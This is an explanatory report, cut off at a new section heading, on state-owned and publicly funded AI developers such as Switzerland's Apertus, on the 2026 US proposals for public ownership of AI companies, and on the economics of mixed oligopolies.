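# Public and state-owned development of frontier AI and its effect on industry norms

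## What a public AI developer is and which norms it might change

A public AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models and is owned, controlled or mainly funded by one or more states. Such organisations exist, but a handful of private companies build most frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. In *Policy 101*, a primer from a Harvard research group, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir describe this concentration as a problem of accountability and access, and they recommend that governments build alternatives.

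In 2026 that recommendation moved from policy papers into American electoral politics. Some of its supporters expect a public developer to produce good public models and also to change the industry norms that private companies follow. An industry norm is a practice that most firms in an industry follow and expect of each other, whether or not a law requires it.

A public AI developer can change private firms' norms only if those firms stay in business. Economists call a market a mixed oligopoly when it has only a few firms and at least one of them is public and pursues something other than profit. The political term is "public option", a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them. Americans know the term from the long debate over a government health plan that would compete with private insurers. Nationalising the whole industry would be a different policy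 because it would leave no private firms to influence.

"Public AI" is a looser term. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, use it for two policies at once: public provision of parts of the AI supply chain, and regulation of private AI companies on the model of public utilities. They divide the supply chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. A government can be active in one of these layers and absent from the next. Building data centres does not make a state a developer, and neither does lending computing time to researchers, as the United States does through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that Sitaraman and Pascal consider small and not truly public. "Sovereign AI" is a further source of confusion. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, point out that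 a country can invest heavily in domestic AI infrastructure and still have no guarantee of public control over it. (The Sanders of this pair is Nathan E. Sanders, a different person from Senator Bernie Sanders, whose plan the two were answering.)

### Five forms of public ownership

People who call for public ownership of AI may mean any of at least five arrangements, which differ in who sets the research agenda and who decides when to release a model.

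In a government laboratory, civil servants do the research inside a ministry or agency. Several of NASA's research centres work this way. The legislature sets the budget and the agency's leaders choose the programme. Those leaders, and the minister or president above them, would also decide whether to release a model. An election can therefore change the agenda and the release policy.

A state-owned enterprise sells goods or services, and a government controls it through ownership. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which sells electricity in the American South, is a long-standing example. The government appoints the board, while managers choose what to develop, taking into account what customers will buy. Managers would also decide on release unless the government intervened. An enterprise that depends on sales faces some of the same pressure to release early as a private rival, so public ownership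 alone is weak evidence of how cautious it would be.

The American phrase "national lab" usually means a publicly owned laboratory that a contractor runs. The state owns the site and equipment and funds the work, while a university, company or joint venture employs the scientists. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, operate this way. The department sets missions and budgets, and the contractor's staff propose and carry out the projects. The department has the final say on releasing anything sensitive, which would probably include every release of a frontier model.

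Researchers have the most freedom in a publicly funded university project or a consortium of several states. They write the plan, the funders approve it, and the universities release the results under the terms of the grant, which often favour open publication. Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions, was developed in roughly this way. When several states fund the work, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN, a council of their delegates approves the programme. This protects the programme from a change of policy by any one government but can also slow it down.

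An equity stake, meaning shares in a private company that the state holds with or without voting rights, differs from the other arrangements because the state develops nothing itself. The US government agreed in 2025 to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its stock, and according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* it received no seat on the board. Intel's managers still set the research agenda and decide what to sell and when. Some stakes give the state more control. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the government veto certain corporate decisions. A similar veto in an AI company could stop a release, but it could not start a line of safety research that the company did not want to pursue.

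These categories overlap in practice. A state that holds more than half of a company's votes can appoint its managers and so turn an investment into a state-owned enterprise, and a laboratory can sell its services. The distinctions still matter for claims about norms, because a government that wants to prove that longer testing is workable must be able to set an organisation's testing and release policy, which a shareholder without votes cannot do.

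### The private practices in question

Safety testing and the decision to release belong together because, before it releases a frontier model, a company has to choose which dangers to test for and what result would make it hold the model back. Several large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Much of the harm at issue would be an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. For example, the customer who pays for a model does not bear the cost of a cyberattack that someone else carries out with it.

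Outside checks on this work are only now becoming common practice. In late September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December they accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor of model safety and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal controls in place. The companies have so far only promised external audits, but if they keep to these dates, such audits will start to look like a norm.

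Disclosure covers what a company tells outsiders about its models, training data and failures. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a "system card" with each major model, which describes the tests and their results, but they keep most details of training data and methods private. As CNA reports them, the accord's milestones do not require the auditor's findings to be published. Congress may ask for more disclosure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help build new models.

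Terms of access determine who may use a model, at what price, and whether they can run it on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models and keep the models' parameters private. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, put these free models only a few months behind the leaders. Private developers therefore already differ on access, and a public developer would have to say which practice it means to strengthen.

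### The proposals of 2026

The American proposals differ most in their aims. Some are meant to give citizens a share of the industry's gains, and others are also meant to change what companies do.

OpenAI's proposals for public ownership focus on sharing the financial gains from AI. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas that OpenAI calls "early and exploratory", includes a Public Wealth Fund, which The Decoder describes as a way to channel the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. By July the idea had become more concrete, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks about public ownership of 5% of the company. The proposal has since expanded beyond OpenAI. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke describe a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, under which six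 large companies would each hand over 5%, worth about $800 billion at current valuations. They think the sum is far too small. Both Altman's plan and their criticism of it concern money, and neither depends on companies changing how they test or release their models.

In an opinion piece in early June, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public has a claim on the proceeds of AI because AI rests on humanity's accumulated writing, art and research. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion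 and expects a 5% annual dividend to pay everyone in the country more than $1,000.

The bill would influence companies' conduct through a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans and to push for policies that help them. In his opinion piece, Sanders also wanted the government to have equal representation on each company's board. With half of the votes, the commission could stop a release, but an opposing bloc of the same size could stop the commission's own proposals, so the plan would give the public the power to block decisions but only weak influence over the research agenda.

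Nathan Sanders and Schneier share both of the senator's aims but doubt that one policy can achieve them. They argue that a state that profits from AI companies has a reason to go easy on them, and they cite Norway's oil wealth as a case where the state came to depend on the companies it owned. They would raise the money through taxes instead, such as a tax on the energy data centres use. To influence companies' conduct, they propose a public option, in which public institutions develop and run their own models. These models would provide a "competitive baseline" that private companies would have to meet or exceed to win business. Of all the proposals, theirs makes the most direct claim that a public developer would change private practice, but their evidence for it is thin. They present Apertus as suggestive but concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic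 models on performance.

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein had called for a publicly controlled frontier model a week earlier, on 31 May. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) contains an AI-written summary of his column, which lists the model with other proposals, including subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and guaranteed government purchases of AI tools that solve public problems. According to the summary, Klein's main concern is that the benefits of AI will not reach the public without deliberate investment. That is a reason to have a public model even if no private company changes anything in response.

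Others would go further than a public option. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) holds that the case for exceeding Senator Sanders's half share is stronger than most people realise. Schneier and Sanders returned to the subject in August, proposing that if financial markets lose faith in OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should take over the companies, manage their research like that of national labs and run their computing like a water or power utility. This would change the two companies' conduct by changing their owner. Any influence on the remaining private developers would be a further step, which the August essay discusses only briefly.

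Opponents reject most of these forms of public involvement together. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer groups "hard" nationalisation with "soft" equity stakes and objects that both replace market discovery with political decisions, with officials choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. His objection applies more to nationalisation than to a public option, which would add one developer to the market and leave the others to make their own choices.

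The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the more practical difficulty in *The government has no business in AI*, a direct reply to Klein that the Washington Examiner (2026) published on 7 June. The institute argues that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished because the state is not set up to produce commercial services quickly. It points to the tax authority's outdated software and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website. Sitaraman and Pascal instead blame the Healthcare.gov failure on the habit of contracting such work out, and they want the government to hire its own technical staff. The institute also objects to the cost. It argues that the state would have to bid for the same scarce engineers and processors as the richest companies in the world, and that legislators would fight over where to put the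 data centres. Schneier and Sanders insist on civil-service pay, which adds to the worry about hiring engineers. If the institute is right about speed, a public developer could not take many customers from the leading companies, but it might still publish test methods that those companies could copy.

### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This gives the proposals only limited help, because President Trump stays in office and the new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override his veto. Sanders's fund bill also expires with the old Congress at the start of January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. The AI bill he has announced for the new year is a different one. He will reintroduce a measure to suspend advanced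 AI development and ban superintelligence, according to an Axios report relayed by the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro in *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. Much of the other activity that Lau and colleagues describe is oversight and regulation, including investigations of AI companies and Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act.

Public shareholding, by contrast, has grown without Congress. CBS News cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, of 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has taken stakes, and reports that the president has considered adding the chipmaker Nvidia. According to CoinGape, when TIME magazine raised the possibility of stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might". *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic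 had held no such talks as of July. Democrats in Congress intend to examine the existing stakes in 2027. Public ownership in the United States is therefore growing through shareholding, in which the government trains no models, while a federal frontier developer remains a proposal.

### Four channels of influence

If a government did build such a developer, it could influence private companies in four ways. First, it would compete with them, drawing customers away from companies that fail to match its price or visible quality. Second, it would demonstrate that a practice such as longer testing is feasible, and regulators could then use its costs and methods as a yardstick for judging private companies. Third, if it disclosed its data, methods and test results, secrecy would become harder for its rivals to justify, or less valuable to them. Fourth, if it provided a service to everyone on the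 same terms, it would set a minimum that private companies have to better to keep their users.

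## The public AI developers that exist and their distance from the frontier

A public developer can compete with private companies, or set an example for them, only with the models it can build. Several states already fund AI developers. Switzerland's Apertus, one of the best-documented publicly funded projects, shows what universities can build with a public supercomputer and how far they remain behind the leading companies.

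### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, which granted the project its computing time. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's first version, released in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It lists a core team of 17 people and about 70 further contributors, most of them from the three institutions.

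Both models were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. The text covered 1,811 languages, including Romansh, the least spoken of Switzerland's four national languages, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English.

The most unusual part of the project is that it applied website owners' objections to text collected before they objected. Owners can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. Developers that respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so text from owners who object later stays in the older copies. The Swiss team looked up the January 2025 versions of the files for the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text. It then removed everything those files blocked, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the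 multilingual ones. Where the team could not find a file, it treated the text as usable, so the rule did not protect owners who had never heard of robots.txt.

The Swiss team also tried to stop the models from reciting their training data. Training normally scores a model on how well it predicts every token. The team left about 2% of tokens out of the score, using a rule that depends on the 50 tokens before each one. An identical passage therefore has the same gaps every time it appears, and the model never learns it in full. To test the method, the researchers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and asked the finished models to continue them. On average, the output resembled the originals no more than it did for passages the team had not planted. However, the model reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages largely intact, all from much-copied works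 such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these works with slightly different layouts, so the gaps fall in different places and the model can learn the full text.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the model's weights under a permissive licence, along with intermediate versions, the training code, the test suites and the scripts that rebuild the training data. Outsiders can therefore check claims about what the model was trained on. Most companies that release open-weight models publish the final weights and very little about the data.

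Apertus still depends on private developers in several places. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is adapted from one by the French company Mistral. The team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of 11 principles for politically and morally contested questions and surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with the principles. But the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score Apertus's draft answers against the charter.

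Apertus is not unusually cautious about harmful requests either. On HarmBench, where a lower score means a model complies with fewer harmful requests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 31.9, compared with 10.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 38.8 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team chose not to work on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering, because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. It left that work to whoever deploys the model. The developers also tested by hand for risks including help with weapons and medical disinformation, and found nothing they thought justified a delay. This is reasonable for a model of modest ability, but it also means that Apertus has not yet forced a public body to decide whether to hold back a model with dangerous capabilities.

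Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some early users called the model "unusable". A year later it had passed four million downloads, and the project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office, which handles sensitive papers in many languages, benefits most. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a search tool for residents' questions but has not used it in client projects. Swissinfo notes that downloads are weak evidence of use. Seventy known deployments is also a small number for a general-purpose model.

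In June 2026 the project released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. Version 1.5 followed in July with image understanding and better reasoning. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reported in October that the next major version was already in training and was planned for release in 2027.

### Other public developers

Spain's government funds ALIA, a programme centred on the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public body. The centre trains the Salamandra family of models, with an emphasis on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Its largest model, ALIA-40b, has 40 billion parameters.

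Singapore has taken a cheaper approach. AI Singapore, a national programme, produces the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages under a S$70 million effort that the government announced in 2023. Much of its recent work adapts models that others have trained, which saves most of the cost of training but means that the original developers have already decided what data to collect. One version builds on Apertus, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team chose it because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model.

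The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, has trained a model from scratch that is far larger than Spain's. Its Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, covers a wider range of research than the others and also studies AI risk. It too built on a private company's work, starting its July 2025 scientific model, Intern-S1, from a language model that Alibaba had already trained.

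The European Union pays for part of OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, research centres and companies that began work in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call it the largest current EU-funded project to create open multilingual models. They favour more public AI, which gives their criticism of Europe's record more weight. They write that separate national projects for Finnish, Norwegian, Italian and other languages produced useful models but split public computing so many ways that no project had enough for a frontier model.

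### Measuring the gap

Computing power gives the simplest measure of distance. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. For the larger Apertus model this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculated this in more detail and got 6.74 × 10²⁴. The same rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B, so the Swiss run used more compute, although its model has fewer than half as many parameters.

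Grok 4, the leading model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out two months before Apertus. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 75 times as many as Apertus took. This is an outside estimate, but if it were off by a factor of two in either direction, the ratio would still be between about 37 and 150.

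A model's quality depends on training methods as well as computing, so better methods can make up for some of a shortfall in computing. In a small-scale trial, the Swiss team's design reached the same training result as a standard one with 30–40% fewer tokens. That saving is valuable to a university, but it closes little of a 75-fold gap in computing.

Test scores are another measure of the distance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the same tests on Apertus and on other models that anyone can download. The table gives percentage scores for five of them.

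| Model | Developer | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Swiss knowledge (SwitzerlandQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 69.6 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 67.2 |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 52.4 | 5.2 | 27.2 | 59.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI (US non-profit) | 77.9 | 44.3 | 35.0 | 62.2 |
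| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 86.6 | 67.8 | 46.9 | 70.0 |

The fairest comparison is with the Meta and Alibaba models, which are almost the same size as Apertus. Both date from 2024 and neither was at the frontier when Apertus appeared, yet they solved about twice as many of the maths problems. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%, and Apertus did only a little better. It even trailed on a test of Swiss regional knowledge that its own developers wrote. But it beat both models on a multilingual test of common sense, and it translated Romansh better than Llama 3.3.

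Some of Apertus's users attribute part of the gap to its data rules. Teo told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data and lowers performance, and Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, spoke of a "slight quality gap". But openness cannot explain most of the shortfall in maths, because two smaller models that are also fully open scored higher on the maths test. OLMo 2 has fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus, and SmolLM3, which scored 51.8, has only 3 billion. Hernández-Cano and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation, which is that Apertus, unlike most of the other models, had not gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

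Federico Magnolfi, a colleague of Binaghi's, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the scores. Version 1.5 has since narrowed the gap, though Binaghi still places it below other open-weight models at tasks where it must carry out several steps on its own.

### What it would take to catch up

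Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with everything working, they could train the larger Apertus model in about 90 days on 4,096 of the Nvidia processors in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. The processors would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Based on a rough calculation from these Swiss figures, a public developer would need about 300,000 of the same processors to complete a run of Grok 4's estimated size in 90 days at the same efficiency. Powering them would take about 170 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. Alps has 10,752 processors, so the run would take about seven years on the whole machine.

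Newer processors would shorten that time, but the comparison shows that the Swiss have few options. According to Blick, the project's co-lead Imanol Schlag described Apertus 2.0 as the largest model the project's own infrastructure can train. Better methods may make it much stronger, but the size of the supercomputer limits how far it can improve.

The main Apertus training run took about 6 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $12 million, and a run 75 times as large would cost about $900 million. A rich state could afford that, but a developer needs far more than one successful run.

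Much of the extra computing goes to experiments. The Swiss team wrote that its tight schedule left no time to work out how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, should change for a bigger model. It suspects it set the rate too low for the 70-billion-parameter version. Late in the run, the team also tried a number format that raised speed by about 26%, but the model's errors jumped and the team had to switch back. A company with spare processors could have tested both the learning rate and the number format on smaller models first.

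Public developers also lack users. Tan and colleagues point out that private companies learn from people's conversations with their products and seldom share that data. The Apertus team began collecting some in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant Lumo. Blick reports that users can choose to share anonymised chats with the research team. This gives the team little data compared with what the makers of ChatGPT receive every day.

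A public developer would also have to keep funding new models, because one that reached the frontier would soon fall behind. Magnolfi called two years "enormous" in an industry that moves forward every three months. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for research, and Swissinfo reports that this allocation is debated. Each new generation would renew the debate, because climate scientists and physicists want the same machines.

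Money may not solve the staffing problem. Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, responds to Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He calls the workforce the biggest hurdle and rejects their hope that government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff". He argues that people with these skills can always leave for a private company, so the government would need competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He gives no figures on pay or departures. Apertus shows that a public project can recruit capable researchers, but it did so through universities, for a model well short of the frontier.

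Lockwood also objects to Sitaraman and Pascal's preference for in-house work, arguing that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have provided national computing through contractors for decades, and that AI companies and public researchers already share open software such as PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models. His complaint therefore applies most strongly to a government laboratory. A national lab would avoid some of it because the contractor running the lab could set its own salaries, although the public would still pay them.

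### Plans for a public frontier laboratory

Some supporters of public AI think countries should combine their efforts. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) presents a proposal by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and the economist Diane Coyle for an international laboratory with public and private partners. Their model is Airbus, which European governments set up because no single European company could match the American aircraft maker Boeing. They argue that Europe, Canada, Japan and others already spend billions on national AI plans and could reach the frontier if they coordinated.

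Airbus is an encouraging precedent for cooperation, but less so for speed. It took about three decades to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries, and it could catch up that slowly because an airliner design sells for many years. A frontier model loses its lead within months. An AI consortium would have to negotiate its members' shares of the work and money while its competitors trained their next models.

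Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks such proposals underestimate the task. He wrote *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) in June, after the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, and barely considered the effects on allied countries. He concludes that a country has to own a frontier developer if it believes that frontier AI is decisive and that access to American AI is unreliable. He thinks nobody has tried this yet, and dismisses European efforts as "massively underfunded subsidies" for research that would produce results too late. Reed, introducing a podcast interview with Leicht, puts his estimate of the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. That is more than ten thousand times the budget of OpenEuroLLM.

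Leicht expects the United States to put pressure on the project and to tempt members away one at a time with data centres and exemptions from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and names the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. They would have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance to make leaving difficult. Leicht is himself sceptical, and says the essay can be read either as a plan or as a demonstration that the idea could never work.

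The compute figures support Leicht's description of the past. Apertus had a seventy-fifth of a rival's computing power, so its weakness is poor evidence that states cannot reach the frontier. The figures do not show that a serious attempt would succeed. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, thinks no middle power can feasibly match the scale and spending of the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* agrees that middle powers cannot compete across the whole industry, and identifies robotics and manufacturing as their best opening. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests a cheaper first step, in which these countries would pool their control over parts of the supply chain to bargain for access to frontier models. If bargaining failed, the same coalition could build its own.

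These objections apply mainly to countries outside the United States and China. An American public developer would not have to fear foreign export controls or hold a coalition together, and the country already has the data centres and engineers. Its difficulties would be Lockwood's recruitment problem and getting Congress to pay for each new generation of models.

### Private companies' response so far

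Public developers have already influenced one another and some of their users. AI Singapore built on Apertus because of its openness, and EPFL presented a fully open framework for medical AI that draws on the model. Blick reports that more than ten providers host Apertus, including Swisscom and Infomaniak. Hosting it gives their customers another choice but does not change how any private developer trains, tests or releases its own models.

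Such a change would be easy to recognise. For instance, Meta or Mistral might start applying new opt-outs to old data and cite the Swiss method as a reason. Swissinfo's review of Apertus's first year mentions users, critics and developers who adapted the model, but no private developer that changed its own practice because of it. This is to be expected at Apertus's present level, since a company that loses few customers to a public model faces little commercial pressure from it. Any influence would have to come from the example Apertus sets.

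The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done something closer to what supporters of public AI hope for. In July 2025, it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar policies in 2023, so the public laboratory took up an idea that began with private companies. It could still spread that idea among Chinese developers. Showing this influence would require evidence that a company changed its testing because of the Shanghai framework, since a company that adopts a similar policy might instead be copying Anthropic or anticipating regulation.

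## How a public competitor changes rivals' prices and visible quality

A private company has to respond to a public competitor when its customers might leave. Economists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with small mathematical models of a mixed oligopoly. In some models, a public competitor leads private firms to offer more for less money, and in others it has the opposite effect.

### The private firm's best reply

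Poyago-Theotoky's *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* sets out the standard model. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. For example, suppose the market price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its own output, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

A private firm maximises profit. Selling one more unit lowers the price of everything it sells, so it stops well before the price has fallen to the cost of the last unit. If the other firm produces q₀, the private firm earns most by producing

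q₁ = (100 − q₀) / 3.

Economists call this its best reply. If both firms are private, both follow this rule, each produces 25 units, and the price is 50.

Suppose the government owns the other firm and tells it to maximise welfare, meaning the firms' profits plus consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. The public firm expands until the price equals the cost of its last unit, which gives q₀ = (100 − q₁) / 2. Solving the two equations together gives an output of 40 units for the public firm and 20 for the private firm, and the price falls to 40. The private firm still maximises only its own profit, but the public firm's extra output leaves it a smaller market, and its profit drops from about 938 to 600.

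If both firms had the same constant cost per unit, the public firm would supply the whole market at cost and the private firm would produce nothing. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that costs rise with output or that the public firm is less efficient. But a public AI developer with a model as good as its rivals' could drive them out of the market by selling unlimited access at the cost of running it.

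### Why private firms misjudge quality

Companies also compete on quality. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains why a profit-seeking firm tends to choose the wrong level of it. The firm responds to its marginal buyer, who is almost indifferent between buying and not buying, whereas the value of an improvement to society depends on all the buyers, and therefore on the average one.

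A hypothetical AI company has 100 subscribers who all pay the same monthly price. It could make its model more accurate for $400 a month. The average subscriber would pay $6 more for the improvement, so it is worth $600 in total. But the subscriber closest to cancelling would pay only $2 more. If the company wants to keep everyone, it can raise the price by only $2, which brings in $200, so it leaves the model as it is. If the subscriber closest to cancelling instead cares more about accuracy than the average one does, the company will spend too much on it. Selling several plans at different prices reduces the problem, because the company can then charge keen customers more.

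A public firm that maximised welfare would make the $400 improvement. It would have to know how much the average subscriber values the improvement, and Spence points out that prices do not reveal this. Most of the models assume that the public firm already has this information.

### An example with two tiers of quality

Lutz and Pezzino (2010), in *Mixed oligopoly, vertical product differentiation and fixed quality-dependent costs*, combine price and quality in one model. How much each buyer cares about quality is measured by a number t, and buyers are spread evenly between t = 0 and t = 1. A buyer who pays price p for a product of quality s gains t × s − p. Each buyer chooses whichever of the two products gives the larger gain, or buys nothing if neither is worth its price.

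A firm pays s²/2 to reach quality s, regardless of how many customers it serves. This fixed cost resembles research spending and is a reasonable first approximation of the cost of training an AI model, although larger models also cost more to run for each user.

The firms first choose their quality, then compete for customers. The public firm chooses its quality to maximise welfare but then tries to make a profit like any other firm. Lutz and Pezzino compare this firm to a public hospital where medical staff decide the quality of care and profit-minded managers set the charges.

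The table gives their results. The numbers have no natural unit, so only the comparisons between them matter.

| Competition and ownership | Upper-tier quality | Upper-tier price | Lower-tier quality | Lower-tier price | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, both firms private | 0.2533 | 0.1077 | 0.0482 | 0.0102 | 0.0432 | 0.0691 |
| Prices, public firm in lower tier | 0.2779 | 0.0812 | 0.1352 | 0.0198 | 0.0724 | 0.0765 |
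| Prices, public firm in upper tier | 0.3752 | 0.1672 | 0.0525 | 0.0117 | 0.0592 | 0.0771 |
| Quantities, both firms private | 0.2519 | 0.1136 | 0.0902 | 0.0248 | 0.0402 | 0.0624 |
| Quantities, public firm in lower tier | 0.2504 | 0.1201 | 0.0394 | 0.0103 | 0.0350 | 0.0632 |
| Quantities, public firm in upper tier | 0.3738 | 0.1768 | 0.0770 | 0.0203 | 0.0541 | 0.0702 |

When firms compete on price, a public firm in the lower tier offers almost three times the quality that a private firm would offer there. Facing a much closer rival, the private firm above it raises its quality by about 10% to stay ahead, but still has to cut its price by about 25%. The share of people who buy either product rises from 79% to 85%. The private firm loses more than two-thirds of its profit, and the public firm makes a loss of 0.0035, which taxpayers would have to cover.

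When the public firm takes the upper tier, welfare is slightly higher, at 0.0771, and the firm also makes a profit. But it has much less influence on its rival, whose quality rises only from 0.0482 to 0.0525 while its price goes up. Most of the benefit comes from the public product itself. In this model, a government that wants to change what the leading private firm offers has more effect with a strong second-best product than with the best one.

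### Why the result changes when firms compete in quantities

The lower half of the table covers the case where firms decide how much to supply and the market sets the price. A public firm in the lower tier then chooses less than half the quality a private firm would. The private firm in the upper tier raises its price and slightly lowers its quality, the reverse of what happens under price competition.

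The reason is how many people end up with the better product, which the private firm sells. Under price competition, an improvement in the public product forces the private firm to cut its price, so it sells more. Under quantity competition, the same improvement draws buyers away from the private firm, so it sells less. Serving another customer costs nothing in this model, so welfare is higher when more people have the better product. Under quantity competition, the public firm therefore does best by keeping its own quality down. This raises welfare slightly, but only because the private firm's profit grows by more than buyers and the public firm lose.

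AI companies appear to compete on subscription prices, but they have to build or rent data centres long before they use them. De Donder (2005), in *L'entreprise publique en concurrence*, cites a well-known result that firms which choose their capacity first and their prices second reach the same outcome as firms competing on quantity. The encouraging figures in the upper half of the table therefore seem most relevant when AI companies have spare computing power. When processors are scarce, a company could not serve the extra customers that a price cut would attract.

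Lutz and Pezzino also compare the public firm with a legal minimum standard of quality. Under price competition, the public firm in the lower tier chooses exactly the quality that a welfare-maximising regulator would require. Under quantity competition, a minimum standard that forced the lower-tier firm to improve would reduce welfare, while a public firm still increases welfare. They conclude that public ownership is the more reliable tool, but they leave out bad management and interest groups inside the public firm that pursue their own aims.

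### How close to the frontier a public developer must be

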